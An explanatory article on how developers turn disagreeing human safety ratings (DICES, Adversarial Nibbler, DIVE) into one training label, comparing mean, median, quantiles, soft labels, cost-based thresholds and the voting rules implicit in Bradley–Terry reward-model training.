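# Turning Disagreeing Safety Ratings into One Training Label: Mean, Median, Majority, Soft Labels and Distributions

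## Safety ratings and why raters disagree

A safety rating is a judgment of whether, or how badly, an output of an AI system could cause harm. Companies that build chatbots and image generators collect many of these ratings, mostly from paid workers, to train and test their systems. The raters are people or, in some projects, AI models, and each response, conversation or image they rate is an item. Several raters often judge the same item, and they often disagree. Training still tends to need one target per item, so the developer has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a function that turns all of an item's ratings into one training target. Majority vote and averaging are examples.

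Ratings take a few forms. A binary flag marks an item safe or unsafe, usually with an "unsure" option. A harm score places the item on a scale, such as 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). In a pairwise comparison, the item is a pair of responses to the same prompt, and the rater picks the better or safer one. Each form omits some information. For example, a flag doesn't record severity, so a crude joke and a recipe for nerve gas can get the same mark. A comparison doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, since the rater may be choosing the less dangerous of two dangerous answers.

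### What developers train on the ratings

Developers use some of the ratings to train safety classifiers. A classifier labels an item safe or unsafe, or gives a probability that it is unsafe, and developers use it to filter out bad outputs before a user sees them. Other ratings are used to train reward models. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train the language model that writes a chatbot's replies, making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A wrong label may therefore let a harmful output past the filter if it is used to train a classifier, or change what the chatbot writes if it is used to train a reward model.

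Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, and the usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a single reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 8 of 11 raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead for that pair, taken alone, is ln(8/3), or about 0.98. The formula has no term for the rater, so the lead is the same whether three raters find A dangerous or all eleven mildly favour A and three choose B by mistake.

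### The DICES dataset

Much of the evidence on how people disagree about chatbot safety comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which contains 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot, each with far more ratings than usual. The people were told to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer in at most five turns, and raters judged its last reply. In the DICES-990 part, 173 raters in India and the United States each rated a share of 990 conversations, so each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the DICES-350 part, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. The designers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic categories, and came reasonably close on race but less close on age.

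Raters answered 16 or 24 detailed questions per conversation, about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe, so each verdict already reflects a strict aggregation rule before anyone combines it with other raters' verdicts. In DICES-350, after a quality check, just over 60% of the 36,400 overall verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

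### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree about the same reply for several reasons. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish unclear instructions, mistakes in carrying out the task, and differing values. Their list should also include a rater's stake in the outcome.

Raters can disagree because the instructions or the item is ambiguous. A policy against "offensive language", for example, doesn't specify whether quoting such language in a lesson is a violation. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each DICES-350 rater's verdicts and compared them with rules fitted to expert labels. Some raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, and others did so when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these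 examples safe, but the instructions didn't settle either case. Images can also be ambiguous. Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic*, read 5,372 comments that raters had left on AI-generated images and found people alarmed by distorted faces or by red paint that looked like blood. Resolving such disagreement takes a clearer policy or more context. Hiring more raters only measures it more precisely.

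Carelessness, taken broadly, includes both raters who click through without paying attention and raters who misunderstand the task. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 and 13 of the 173 in DICES-990 for low-quality work. Signs included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues found a less obvious failure, in which some DICES raters flagged a conversation because the *user* had written something vile, though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The natural responses are training, quality control, and an aggregation rule whose result a few stray ratings cannot change much.

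Some raters pay attention and understand the task but want a particular label to win. The images that Wang and colleagues studied came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to get unsafe pictures out of image generators. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, selected 1,000 of its prompt-and-image pairs, all of which contestants had submitted as unsafe. The majority of a panel trained in safety policy agreed in 24% of cases. That gap overstates the effect of contestants' self-interest, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked pairs on which opinion was split, and the contestants may well have been sincere. Still, contestants have a reason to call an image unsafe whatever it shows. If ratings are averaged, such a rater can pull the result upward by reporting a 5 where the honest score is a 3. Quality control will not catch this, since an interested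 rater can be slow, careful and consistent, so preventing it requires a rule for combining ratings under which raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

Even honest, attentive raters who understand the instructions can disagree. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) opens with a DICES conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 96 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Some of that difference may come from knowledge, since a rater who misses the reference to racist murder sees only a friendly reply. But where raters differ in values, there is no error to correct, and somebody has to decide whose judgment the label should represent.

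Disagreements caused by ambiguity are hard to separate from disagreements over values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means taking a side. They also object that majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats them all alike, whatever their source. Majority vote works for independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but when raters' values conflict, it picks the label favored by whichever group has more raters in the pool.

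A single rating doesn't show which source produced it. A 5 from a rater who recognised a coded insult looks the same as a 5 from a rater who pressed the rightmost button for every item. The rater's record over many items helps to identify the source, including the time taken, the pattern of labels and the features that seem to prompt an "unsafe" label, but the sorting is still rough. Both Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, list separating sincere disagreement from noise as unfinished work, even though they had over a hundred ratings per conversation. Filtering out raters who often disagree risks removing the wrong people, because a rater with unusual but sincere views also disagrees with everyone else a lot.

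### How much do groups differ?

Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 DICES conversations, with 101,286 ratings in total, using a multilevel model. The model gives each rater and each conversation a baseline, because some people flag more of everything and some conversations are worse, and estimates how far gender, age, race and education shift the verdict. The clearest effects came from combinations of these traits. East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than the model would predict from race and gender separately (an effect of −0.78 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.13). South Asian women flagged more than predicted (0.50), though that interval just includes zero. Younger raters flagged more than older ones; one sentence in the paper's results says the reverse, but its estimates, plot and discussion all support this finding. Indigenous raters with no education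 beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe. This is the most striking figure but also the least certain, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71 and only ten Indigenous raters in the pool.

Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed DICES-350 differently, dividing the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result, but combining race and gender did. White men had the highest ratio, 1.26, which was the only one that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, meaning that they agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

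Group differences exist, but a rater's group is a poor predictor of that rater's verdicts. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that demographics accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters across eight datasets. The cultural zone of a rater's country, tested separately, also accounted for about 5%. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) found that most DICES conversations were not polarised, at least on the questions about bias.

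Small average effects can still change individual labels. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by how traditional or secular, and how survival-minded or self-expressive, their populations are. They counted the items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets and 13.1% in DICES-990, but about 3% overall under a stricter threshold. For example, all 5 raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant saw harm in a comment scolding the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the 8 from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did, so without those 5 raters the comment would be labeled harmless in the training data.

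### Experts do not settle it

Experts and crowd raters also disagree. Every DICES-350 conversation has a label from a trust-and-safety expert, one of the staff who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, with a panel of five more experts to verify it. That label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert said unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd's majority did. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule rather than the raters, because the rule flags a conversation only when more than half of them call it unsafe. A lower threshold would have flagged more conversations.

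The pattern reversed for images. Rastogi and colleagues found that policy-trained raters missed many images that a wider pool of 637 people, spread over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, had marked as harmful, especially in the bias category. The way of combining scores mattered here too. Each person in the wider pool gave two scores, for harm to self and harm to others, and the comparison used the higher one, which leans toward finding harm. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of policy expertise from that of background. Expert labels look like one more viewpoint, stricter than the crowd in some areas and more likely to miss harm in others.

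### Three raters and a majority vote

Items ordinarily get far fewer than a hundred ratings each. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a majority vote among a handful of raters, commonly three. Aroyo and colleagues say three to five is the norm, and Rastogi and colleagues give the same range but describe averaging the ratings instead of taking a vote.

The lynching-tree conversation shows this effect. If a developer draws three of its 96 raters at random, the majority will label the chatbot's reply "unsafe" 70% of the time and "safe" 30% of the time. The chance of an "unsafe" label for the same reply is 29% if all three raters are White and 79% if all three are Black.

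The number of raters needed depends on the purpose. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that about 20 per item are enough to trace polarisation to particular groups. For comparing systems reliably on DICES, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number rises from 40 to 100 on one measure once the analysis tracks how each rater behaves across items.

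Newer datasets have broadened the range of raters more than they have increased the number of ratings per item. DIVE, an image dataset by Rastogi and colleagues, is an exception, with 20 to 30 or more five-point ratings per image. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, lists other datasets that keep each person's ratings separate, including PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which gathers preferences in five languages. But PRISM participants rate only their own conversations, so each item has one rating, which isn't enough to measure disagreement. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) has raters judge responses against the law and customs of their own country, and its Indian pool consists of three language groups of four people each.

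### Eleven ratings of one response

Take a chatbot response that eleven people have scored for harm, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe):

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5

If a score of 3 or more counts as "unsafe", four of the eleven raters (0.36) call it unsafe. Three raters drawn at random from this group would return an unsafe majority 28% of the time. The three 5s would look the same whether they came from people who recognised a slur that the others missed, people who judged the user's question instead of the reply, people who were not reading, or campaigners who want this topic off limits.

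That makes these eleven scores a fair test for any aggregation rule, which can be judged on three criteria. The first is whether the rule protects minorities, so that three sincere 5s have some effect on the training target. The second is whether it resists bad raters, so that three careless or dishonest 5s cannot move the target arbitrarily far. These two criteria conflict, because a rule that uses only the scores must treat the three 5s the same way in both cases. The third is whether the rule keeps usable information, so that a model trained on the target could still learn that raters were split on this response but all mildly uneasy about another.

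## What each rule computes

A single label can't match eleven raters who gave four different scores, so every aggregation rule leaves some raters further from the label than others. A loss assigns a penalty to the difference between the label *t* and one rater's score *s*. Each of the common rules gives the label with the smallest total penalty across all raters, for a particular choice of loss.

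| Rule | What it returns | Loss it minimises | Eleven-rater example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by their number | Squared error, (*t* − *s*)² | 2.55 |
| Median | The middle score | Absolute error, the distance between *t* and *s* | 2 |
| Plurality | The most frequent score | Number of raters whose score differs from *t* | 1 |
| Binary majority | The verdict of more than half the raters | Number of mismatched verdicts | "safe" |
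| 80% quantile | The lowest score with at least 80% of the ratings at or below it | Absolute error, with a label that is too low costing four times as much as one that is too high | 5 |
| Maximum | The highest score | The same, at more than ten to one | 5 |
| Soft label | The share of raters in each category | Log loss | 0.36 unsafe |

A veto rule takes the maximum of binary flags, so one "unsafe" verdict marks the item unsafe, though some versions require two or three. A distributional target keeps the whole histogram, which here is 0.36, 0.27, 0.09, 0 and 0.27 for the scores 1 to 5. Every other entry in the table can be calculated from this histogram, but no single entry is enough to recover it.

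### Two derivations

For the mean, write *m* for the average of the *n* scores. For any label *t*,

$$\sum_i (t - s_i)^2 = n(t - m)^2 + \sum_i (s_i - m)^2$$

The cross term drops out because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The last sum doesn't depend on *t*, so the total is smallest when *t* = *m*. In the example, the total is 28.7 at 2.55, 32 at 2 and 95 at 5. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. At a label of 2, the three 5s account for 27 of the 32, which is how three raters pull the mean above the scores of seven others.

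The median minimizes total absolute error, and finding it takes only counting. If the label starts at 1 and moves up in small steps, each step takes it away from every score at or below it and closer to every score above it. Total absolute error therefore falls as long as more scores lie above the label than at or below it. At 1, four scores are at or below the label and seven are above, so moving up reduces the error. At 2, seven are at or below and four are above, so moving further increases it. The median is therefore 2. It would still be 2 if the three 5s were 3s, because only the number of scores above the label matters, not their distance from it.

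A lopsided loss moves the stopping point. Suppose the loss is α per point when the label is too low and 1 − α per point when it is too high. Raising the label by one point then reduces the loss by α for each score above the label and increases it by 1 − α for each score at or below it. Raising the label stops reducing the total loss once the share of scores at or below it reaches α, which happens at the α-quantile. With α = 0.8, the share at or below 3 is only 8/11, or 0.73, and no rater used 4, so the label rises to 5. With eleven ratings, any α above 10/11 makes the label the maximum rating.

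Plurality picks the most frequent score, which by definition has the fewest mismatches. In the example, a label of 1 only narrowly beats a label of 5, with seven mismatches against eight. If one of the four raters who gave a 1 had given a 5, the plurality label would have moved from the bottom of the scale to the top, while the median would have stayed at 2.

With only two categories and an odd number of raters, the median, plurality and majority all give the same label. If safe is coded as 0 and unsafe as 1, the mean is the share of raters who said unsafe.

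### Choosing a rule means choosing a loss

A developer who picks the median treats being four points off for one rater as equal to being one point off for each of four raters. A developer who picks the mean treats the single large error as four times as bad as the four small ones combined. Either choice is a judgment about harm, even if nobody on the team made it consciously. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss function among the design choices that can embed trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety and cost, and argues that the people affected should have a say in it.

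Training with one loss and evaluating with another also causes problems. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and always forecast its true mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician forecast the mean, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. Similarly, a safety model trained to predict mean harm scores but evaluated on absolute error may rank below a worse model that happens to predict low scores.

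Some natural summaries have no matching loss. For example, a cautious developer might want the average of the worst fifth of the ratings, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting shows that, in general, no loss on individual outcomes has this average as its minimiser. The developer can still compute the average for each item and train on the result, but can't train a model to learn it from the ratings one at a time, as they could with a mean or a quantile.

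### Are the steps on the scale equal?

A harm scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning it puts the scores in order but doesn't fix the distances between them. Averaging treats it as an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. The mean therefore stays the same if one rater moves from 1 to 2 and another moves from 5 to 4, even though the first change may matter little and the second may be the difference between a severe harm and a serious one.

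The assumption can change which item looks worse. The example response has a mean of 2.55, so it looks less harmful than a response that all eleven raters scored 3. If severe harm is given a value of 10 instead of 5 and the other values stay the same, the example's mean rises to 3.91 and the order reverses. The order changes even though the raters chose the same categories, because it depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to them.

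The medians are 2 and 3 under either numbering. Absolute error depends on distances, but the counting argument works for any spacing that keeps the order. Gneiting gives the general result that applying any increasing function to the scale transforms the quantiles by the same function. This also covers the cut between 2 and 3. For an odd number of raters, thresholding the median always gives the same verdict as a majority vote on thresholded scores. Thresholding the mean may give a different verdict. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 average 3, which counts as unsafe, although six of the eleven raters called the item safe.

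The median gets this stability by ignoring how severe the upper scores are, which is a real loss when the label is meant to reflect severity. A developer who wants severity to count should openly assign a harm value to each of the five categories and average those values. People who use a dataset can't do this if it includes only mean scores, because a mean of 3 could come from a unanimous 3 or an even split between 1 and 5. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, note that HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, was first released with only mean scores, and that the individual ratings were added later.

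### Soft labels and separate ratings

A soft label is a target for a model that outputs probabilities, and the usual loss for such a model is log loss. If the model gives probability *q* to "unsafe", a rater's "unsafe" verdict costs −ln *q* and a "safe" verdict costs −ln(1 − *q*). Keeping all eleven verdicts as separate training examples gives a total of

$$-4\ln q - 7\ln(1-q)$$

Its slope is −4/*q* + 7/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 4/11, and the curve rises on both sides. Training instead on the soft label, once, gives

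$$-\tfrac{4}{11}\ln q - \tfrac{7}{11}\ln(1-q)$$

This is the first expression divided by eleven, so both have their minimum at the same point. The same algebra works for any number of categories, because grouping identical ratings turns the sum over raters into *n* times the log loss on the histogram. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, give the standard proof that the distribution itself minimises the log loss.

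So keeping every rating and using a soft label are the same method except for how much weight each item gets. Training on separate ratings gives an item with eleven ratings eleven times the weight of an item with one. This can matter only when items have different numbers of ratings. For example, pooling the two parts of DICES rating by rating would give each DICES-350 conversation roughly 1.6 times the weight of a DICES-990 one. Dividing each item's loss by its number of raters removes the difference, and *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) includes this division in its definition of training on separate labels.

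Training on separate ratings is also equivalent to training on their average under squared error, as the algebra for the mean shows, but not under absolute error. With absolute error, training on the eleven harm scores separately leads to a prediction of 2, while training on their average leads to 2.55.

A third method shows the model one randomly drawn verdict per item on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that its expected loss equals the soft-label loss. Individual updates are noisier, and the extra noise grows with disagreement and disappears when raters are unanimous. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with many human labels each, the final loss was 0.50 with a new draw on every pass. As expected, it was higher, at 0.67, when each draw was kept for 50 passes, since the model then saw only one rater's opinion of each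 image during that time. With the full set of votes, random draws and soft labels gave statistically indistinguishable results. With 5 to 50 votes per image, the methods that use one vote at a time did better in every comparison, but with only five runs each, no single difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

If the majority label is "safe", the log loss is −ln(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the response is safe, even though four of eleven raters flagged it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes this as forcing false confidence on ambiguous items.

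The histogram has its own weakness when the categories are ordered. Log loss ignores the order of the five harm scores, so when a rater gives a 5, two models that assigned 5 the same probability get the same loss, even if one put the rest on 4 and the other put it on 1. The target also gives 4 a probability of zero because none of the eleven raters chose it, though a twelfth rater might well do so.

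### From a probability to a flag

Sooner or later someone has to decide whether to block the response. Let *p* be the probability that it is unsafe, let a false alarm cost 1, and let a missed harm cost *c*. Blocking costs 1 − *p* on average, because it is a mistake only if the response was safe. Allowing it costs *cp*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *cp* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

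With *c* = 1 the threshold is one half, which is majority vote if *p* is the share of raters who said unsafe. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses an example in which a missed positive is three times as bad as a false alarm (*c* = 3), which puts the threshold at 0.25. The example response, at 0.36, is allowed when the threshold is one half and blocked when it is 0.25, and the decision changes at *c* = 1.75.

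A developer who labels by majority vote therefore treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is strange for most safety work. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Missing a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the threshold for refusal should change from one transaction to the next. The harm from missing unsafe content varies at least as much, but a single cutoff for crude jokes and nerve-gas recipes assumes that missing either does the same damage.

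A veto rule also implies a value of *c*, which depends on the size of the panel. One flag among *n* raters is a share of 1/*n*, which exceeds the threshold only if *c* is greater than *n* − 1. With three raters, a one-rater veto makes sense only if a missed harm is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. With 123 raters, a missed harm must be more than 122 times as bad. A developer who keeps the veto while hiring more raters therefore makes the policy stricter, perhaps without noticing.

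There may also be a third option, such as sending the response to an expert. If review carries a fixed loss of *r* and always gives the right answer, it has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between *r*/*c* and 1 − *r*. For *c* = 3 and *r* = 0.3, that range is 0.1 to 0.7, and the example response falls well inside it.

These are reasons to store the probability and apply the costs afterwards. A developer could instead build the costs into the training data by giving each safe example a weight of 1/*c*, so that the ordinary threshold of one half produces the right decisions. Elkan derives the general formula for this reweighting but recommends against relying on it, because it had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree learners of the time. Whatever its effect on newer models, reweighting fixes *c* before training, so a developer who changes policy has to train again.

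Log loss suits a developer who hasn't settled on *c*. Ferrer and Ramos show that it is equivalent to adding up decision losses over all thresholds. The Brier score, which is squared error on probabilities, does the same but gives more weight to thresholds near the middle. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant threshold is 1%, where the Brier score puts little weight.

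### When a share of raters is a probability

The threshold formula takes the probability that a response is unsafe. A soft label is the share of raters who judged it unsafe, which is a different quantity, so using it as that probability needs justification.

It is safest to read 4/11 as an estimate of the chance that another rater from the same pool would say "unsafe". The estimate is rough even if the eleven raters were drawn at random, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.65. With three raters, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

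The estimate applies to users in general only if the pool of raters resembles them. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and suggest recruiting by quota and reweighting under-represented groups. Without such steps, the share describes only the people who were hired, as the lynching-tree conversation showed. Using AI models as raters doesn't remove the problem. Oesterling and colleagues had several language models rate BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items, even when both came from the same family.

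If the question has a right answer that raters sometimes miss, the share of raters who flag a response can be far from the probability that it is harmful. Wei and colleagues describe the link between the two with a matrix of error rates. Suppose 30% of a batch is harmful, and raters overlook 40% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. On average they will flag 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 25%, of the batch. The distortion can be much larger for a single response. If the raters err independently, four flags out of eleven are about 4.4 times as likely from a harmful response as from a harmless one, and Bayes' rule gives a 66% probability of harm. If both error rates are instead 30%, the same four flags give a probability of about 3%. The share is 0.36 in both cases, so the developer needs to know the error rates before using it as a probability of harm.

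When raters differ in values, there may be no hidden fact for a probability to describe. The threshold formula can still be used if *p* is the fraction of people who find the response harmful, *c* is the harm to each of them from seeing it, and the harm to each of the others from losing it is set to 1. Blocking when *p* > 1/(1 + *c*) then minimises the total harm across people. This makes the substantial assumption that harms to different people can be compared and added.

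A trained model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and Ferrer and Ramos stress that the match is always relative to some reference. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated to its raters but badly calibrated to actual harm. A calibrated classifier can also be useless. One that returned 0.33 for every DICES-350 conversation would match the overall rate of unsafe verdicts but give no way to distinguish one conversation from another. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticizes scoring models by their overlap with human label distributions, because the overlap doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

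### Other ways to build a soft label

Counting votes is the simplest method and needs the most raters. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, an early example from 2017, divides the number of people who chose a category by the number who answered. It uses about 1,000 extra labels for each of 180 sentence pairs, which is more than most safety projects could afford.

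Asking raters how sure they are gets more information from each one. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), raters name their most probable category and their second choice. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) combines a small pool's labels with the raters' own statements of confidence. Asking for percentages is riskier because people are poor at quantifying their own uncertainty. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) avoided numbers by having about six raters per image answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every possible digit. Each rater's answers become a distribution, and the image's soft label is the average of these distributions.

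In a safety version, a rater might answer "yes" to unsafe and "unsure" to safe. If both answers count fully, that rater contributes 0.5 to the unsafe total. Pavlovic and colleagues also tried giving "unsure" half the weight of "yes", which would raise the contribution to 0.67. Either way, a hesitant rater adds less to the unsafe total than a confident one, a difference that a plain vote count loses. But choosing the weight requires another assumption about what raters mean by their answers.

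A soft label can also come from a statistical model of the raters, which estimates how often each rater errs and the probability that each answer is correct. The threshold formula uses this probability, provided a correct answer exists. A machine classifier can supply the probabilities directly with less effort, but they may not resemble human uncertainty. When Pavlovic and colleagues had people re-rate deliberately ambiguous digits that a model had labelled, the most popular human answer differed from the original label for about a third of the images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

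## The voting rule hidden in reward-model training

The rules described so far combine several ratings of one item. A reward model trained on comparisons also combines ratings across items, because it gives each response a single score for every comparison it appears in. When raters disagree, usually no set of scores fits all the comparisons, and the loss function determines which comparisons the model fits badly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind is in effect a collective decision rule. For the Bradley–Terry model, that rule is the Borda count, which voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century.

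Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A gives a full answer with doses, B explains the main risk and tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and C refuses. Three of five raters rank A over B over C. The other two think giving doses is dangerous and rank B over C over A.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average share | Majority wins |
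|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B (careful answer) | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C (refusal) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

### Raw comparisons give Borda's rule

The average share in the table is the response's Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, in which each response's reward can vary independently, ranks responses by this score.

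To prove it, write *p*(*y*, *z*) for the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*, and σ for the logistic function. If the data contain every pair equally often, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\,\ln \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} p(y,z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

The left side is the Borda score of *y* times the number of alternatives. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides makes the sum on the right run over all responses, including *y*. The right side is then *f*(*r<sub>y</sub>*), where *f*(*t*) = Σ σ(*t* − *r<sub>z</sub>*) is the same function for every response. Since *f* increases with *t*, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

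*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, traces the equation back to Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to reward models and points out that it gives raters a reason to misreport. The paper adds a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a single finite solution. The proof still works because the penalty only adds another increasing term to *f*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version without the penalty.

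In the medicine example, fixing A's reward at 0 gives B a reward of 0.31 and C a reward of −1.24. B ranks first, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. The fitted rewards imply that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 60% for both. The fit allows these errors because it only has to match A's average win rate against B and C, and the errors cancel in that average.

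B's lead is small, but later training can magnify it. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the language model's original probability of giving a response by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. With β = 10, B's lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of the model giving B rather than A by about 21.

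### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

A developer can instead take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers do this, treating disagreement among raters as noise. Every share in the table then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average share becomes the fraction of opponents it beats by majority. Ranking by that fraction is Copeland's rule. The proof above still applies with these new shares, and A now ranks first because it beats both other responses.

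A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. When such a response exists, Copeland's rule always ranks it first. Fitting raw comparisons may rank it lower, as the example shows and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally.

With majority labels, A always beats B and C in the example, and B always beats C. Widening the gaps between the rewards always improves the fit to such labels, so the gaps grow without limit unless something limits them. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss keeps A's lead over B at 1.76, which implies that 85% of raters prefer A. With a penalty a tenth as large, the lead grows to about 3.4, which implies 97%. The raters actually split 60 to 40 in both cases. Their votes still determine the order of the rewards,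 but the penalty determines the size of the gaps, which later training uses.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend majority labels where a pair has several raters. They also argue that ordinary practice often gives the same guarantee, because usually only one rater judges each comparison, so every label is already 0 or 1. The mathematics is correct, but the "majority" may be one person. If a randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the medicine example, the labels put A first 36% of the time and B first 40%. In the remaining 24% they form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three tie. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If it can't distinguish them, it in effect fits the average of their labels, and so ranks the answers by Borda's rule again.

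### Broad acceptability or majority support

The example shows the best argument for Borda in a safety setting. Two of the five raters think the full answer is worse than no answer, while nobody ranks the careful answer last. If a dangerous response does much more damage than a dull one, a developer has good reason to prefer the response everyone can accept. Borda also gives a 5–0 judgment more weight than a 3–2 one, while majority labels treat them the same.

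The argument for Copeland is strongest when the minority is wrong. Suppose the two dissenters didn't know that the doses are printed on the packet. Then the full answer is safe and more useful, and a Borda ranking would steer the chatbot towards vaguer answers because of their mistake. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that Borda gives bland responses a systematic advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A chatbot trained on Borda rankings could learn to hedge everywhere.

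The Borda winner also depends on which alternatives are in the comparison set. No rater prefers the refusal (C) to the careful answer (B), yet B wins only because C is in the set. Without C, A would beat B by 0.6 to 0.4. More generally, A has the higher Borda score when C makes up less than a fifth of the responses that a developer samples for comparison, and B does when C makes up more than a fifth. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also criticizes the fitted reward for depending on the sampled comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that sampling affects welfare too.

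Language models make this worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. If the comparison set gains three paraphrases of A that raters consider equal to A, C's share falls to a sixth and A overtakes B, even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Near-copies then share a weight, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

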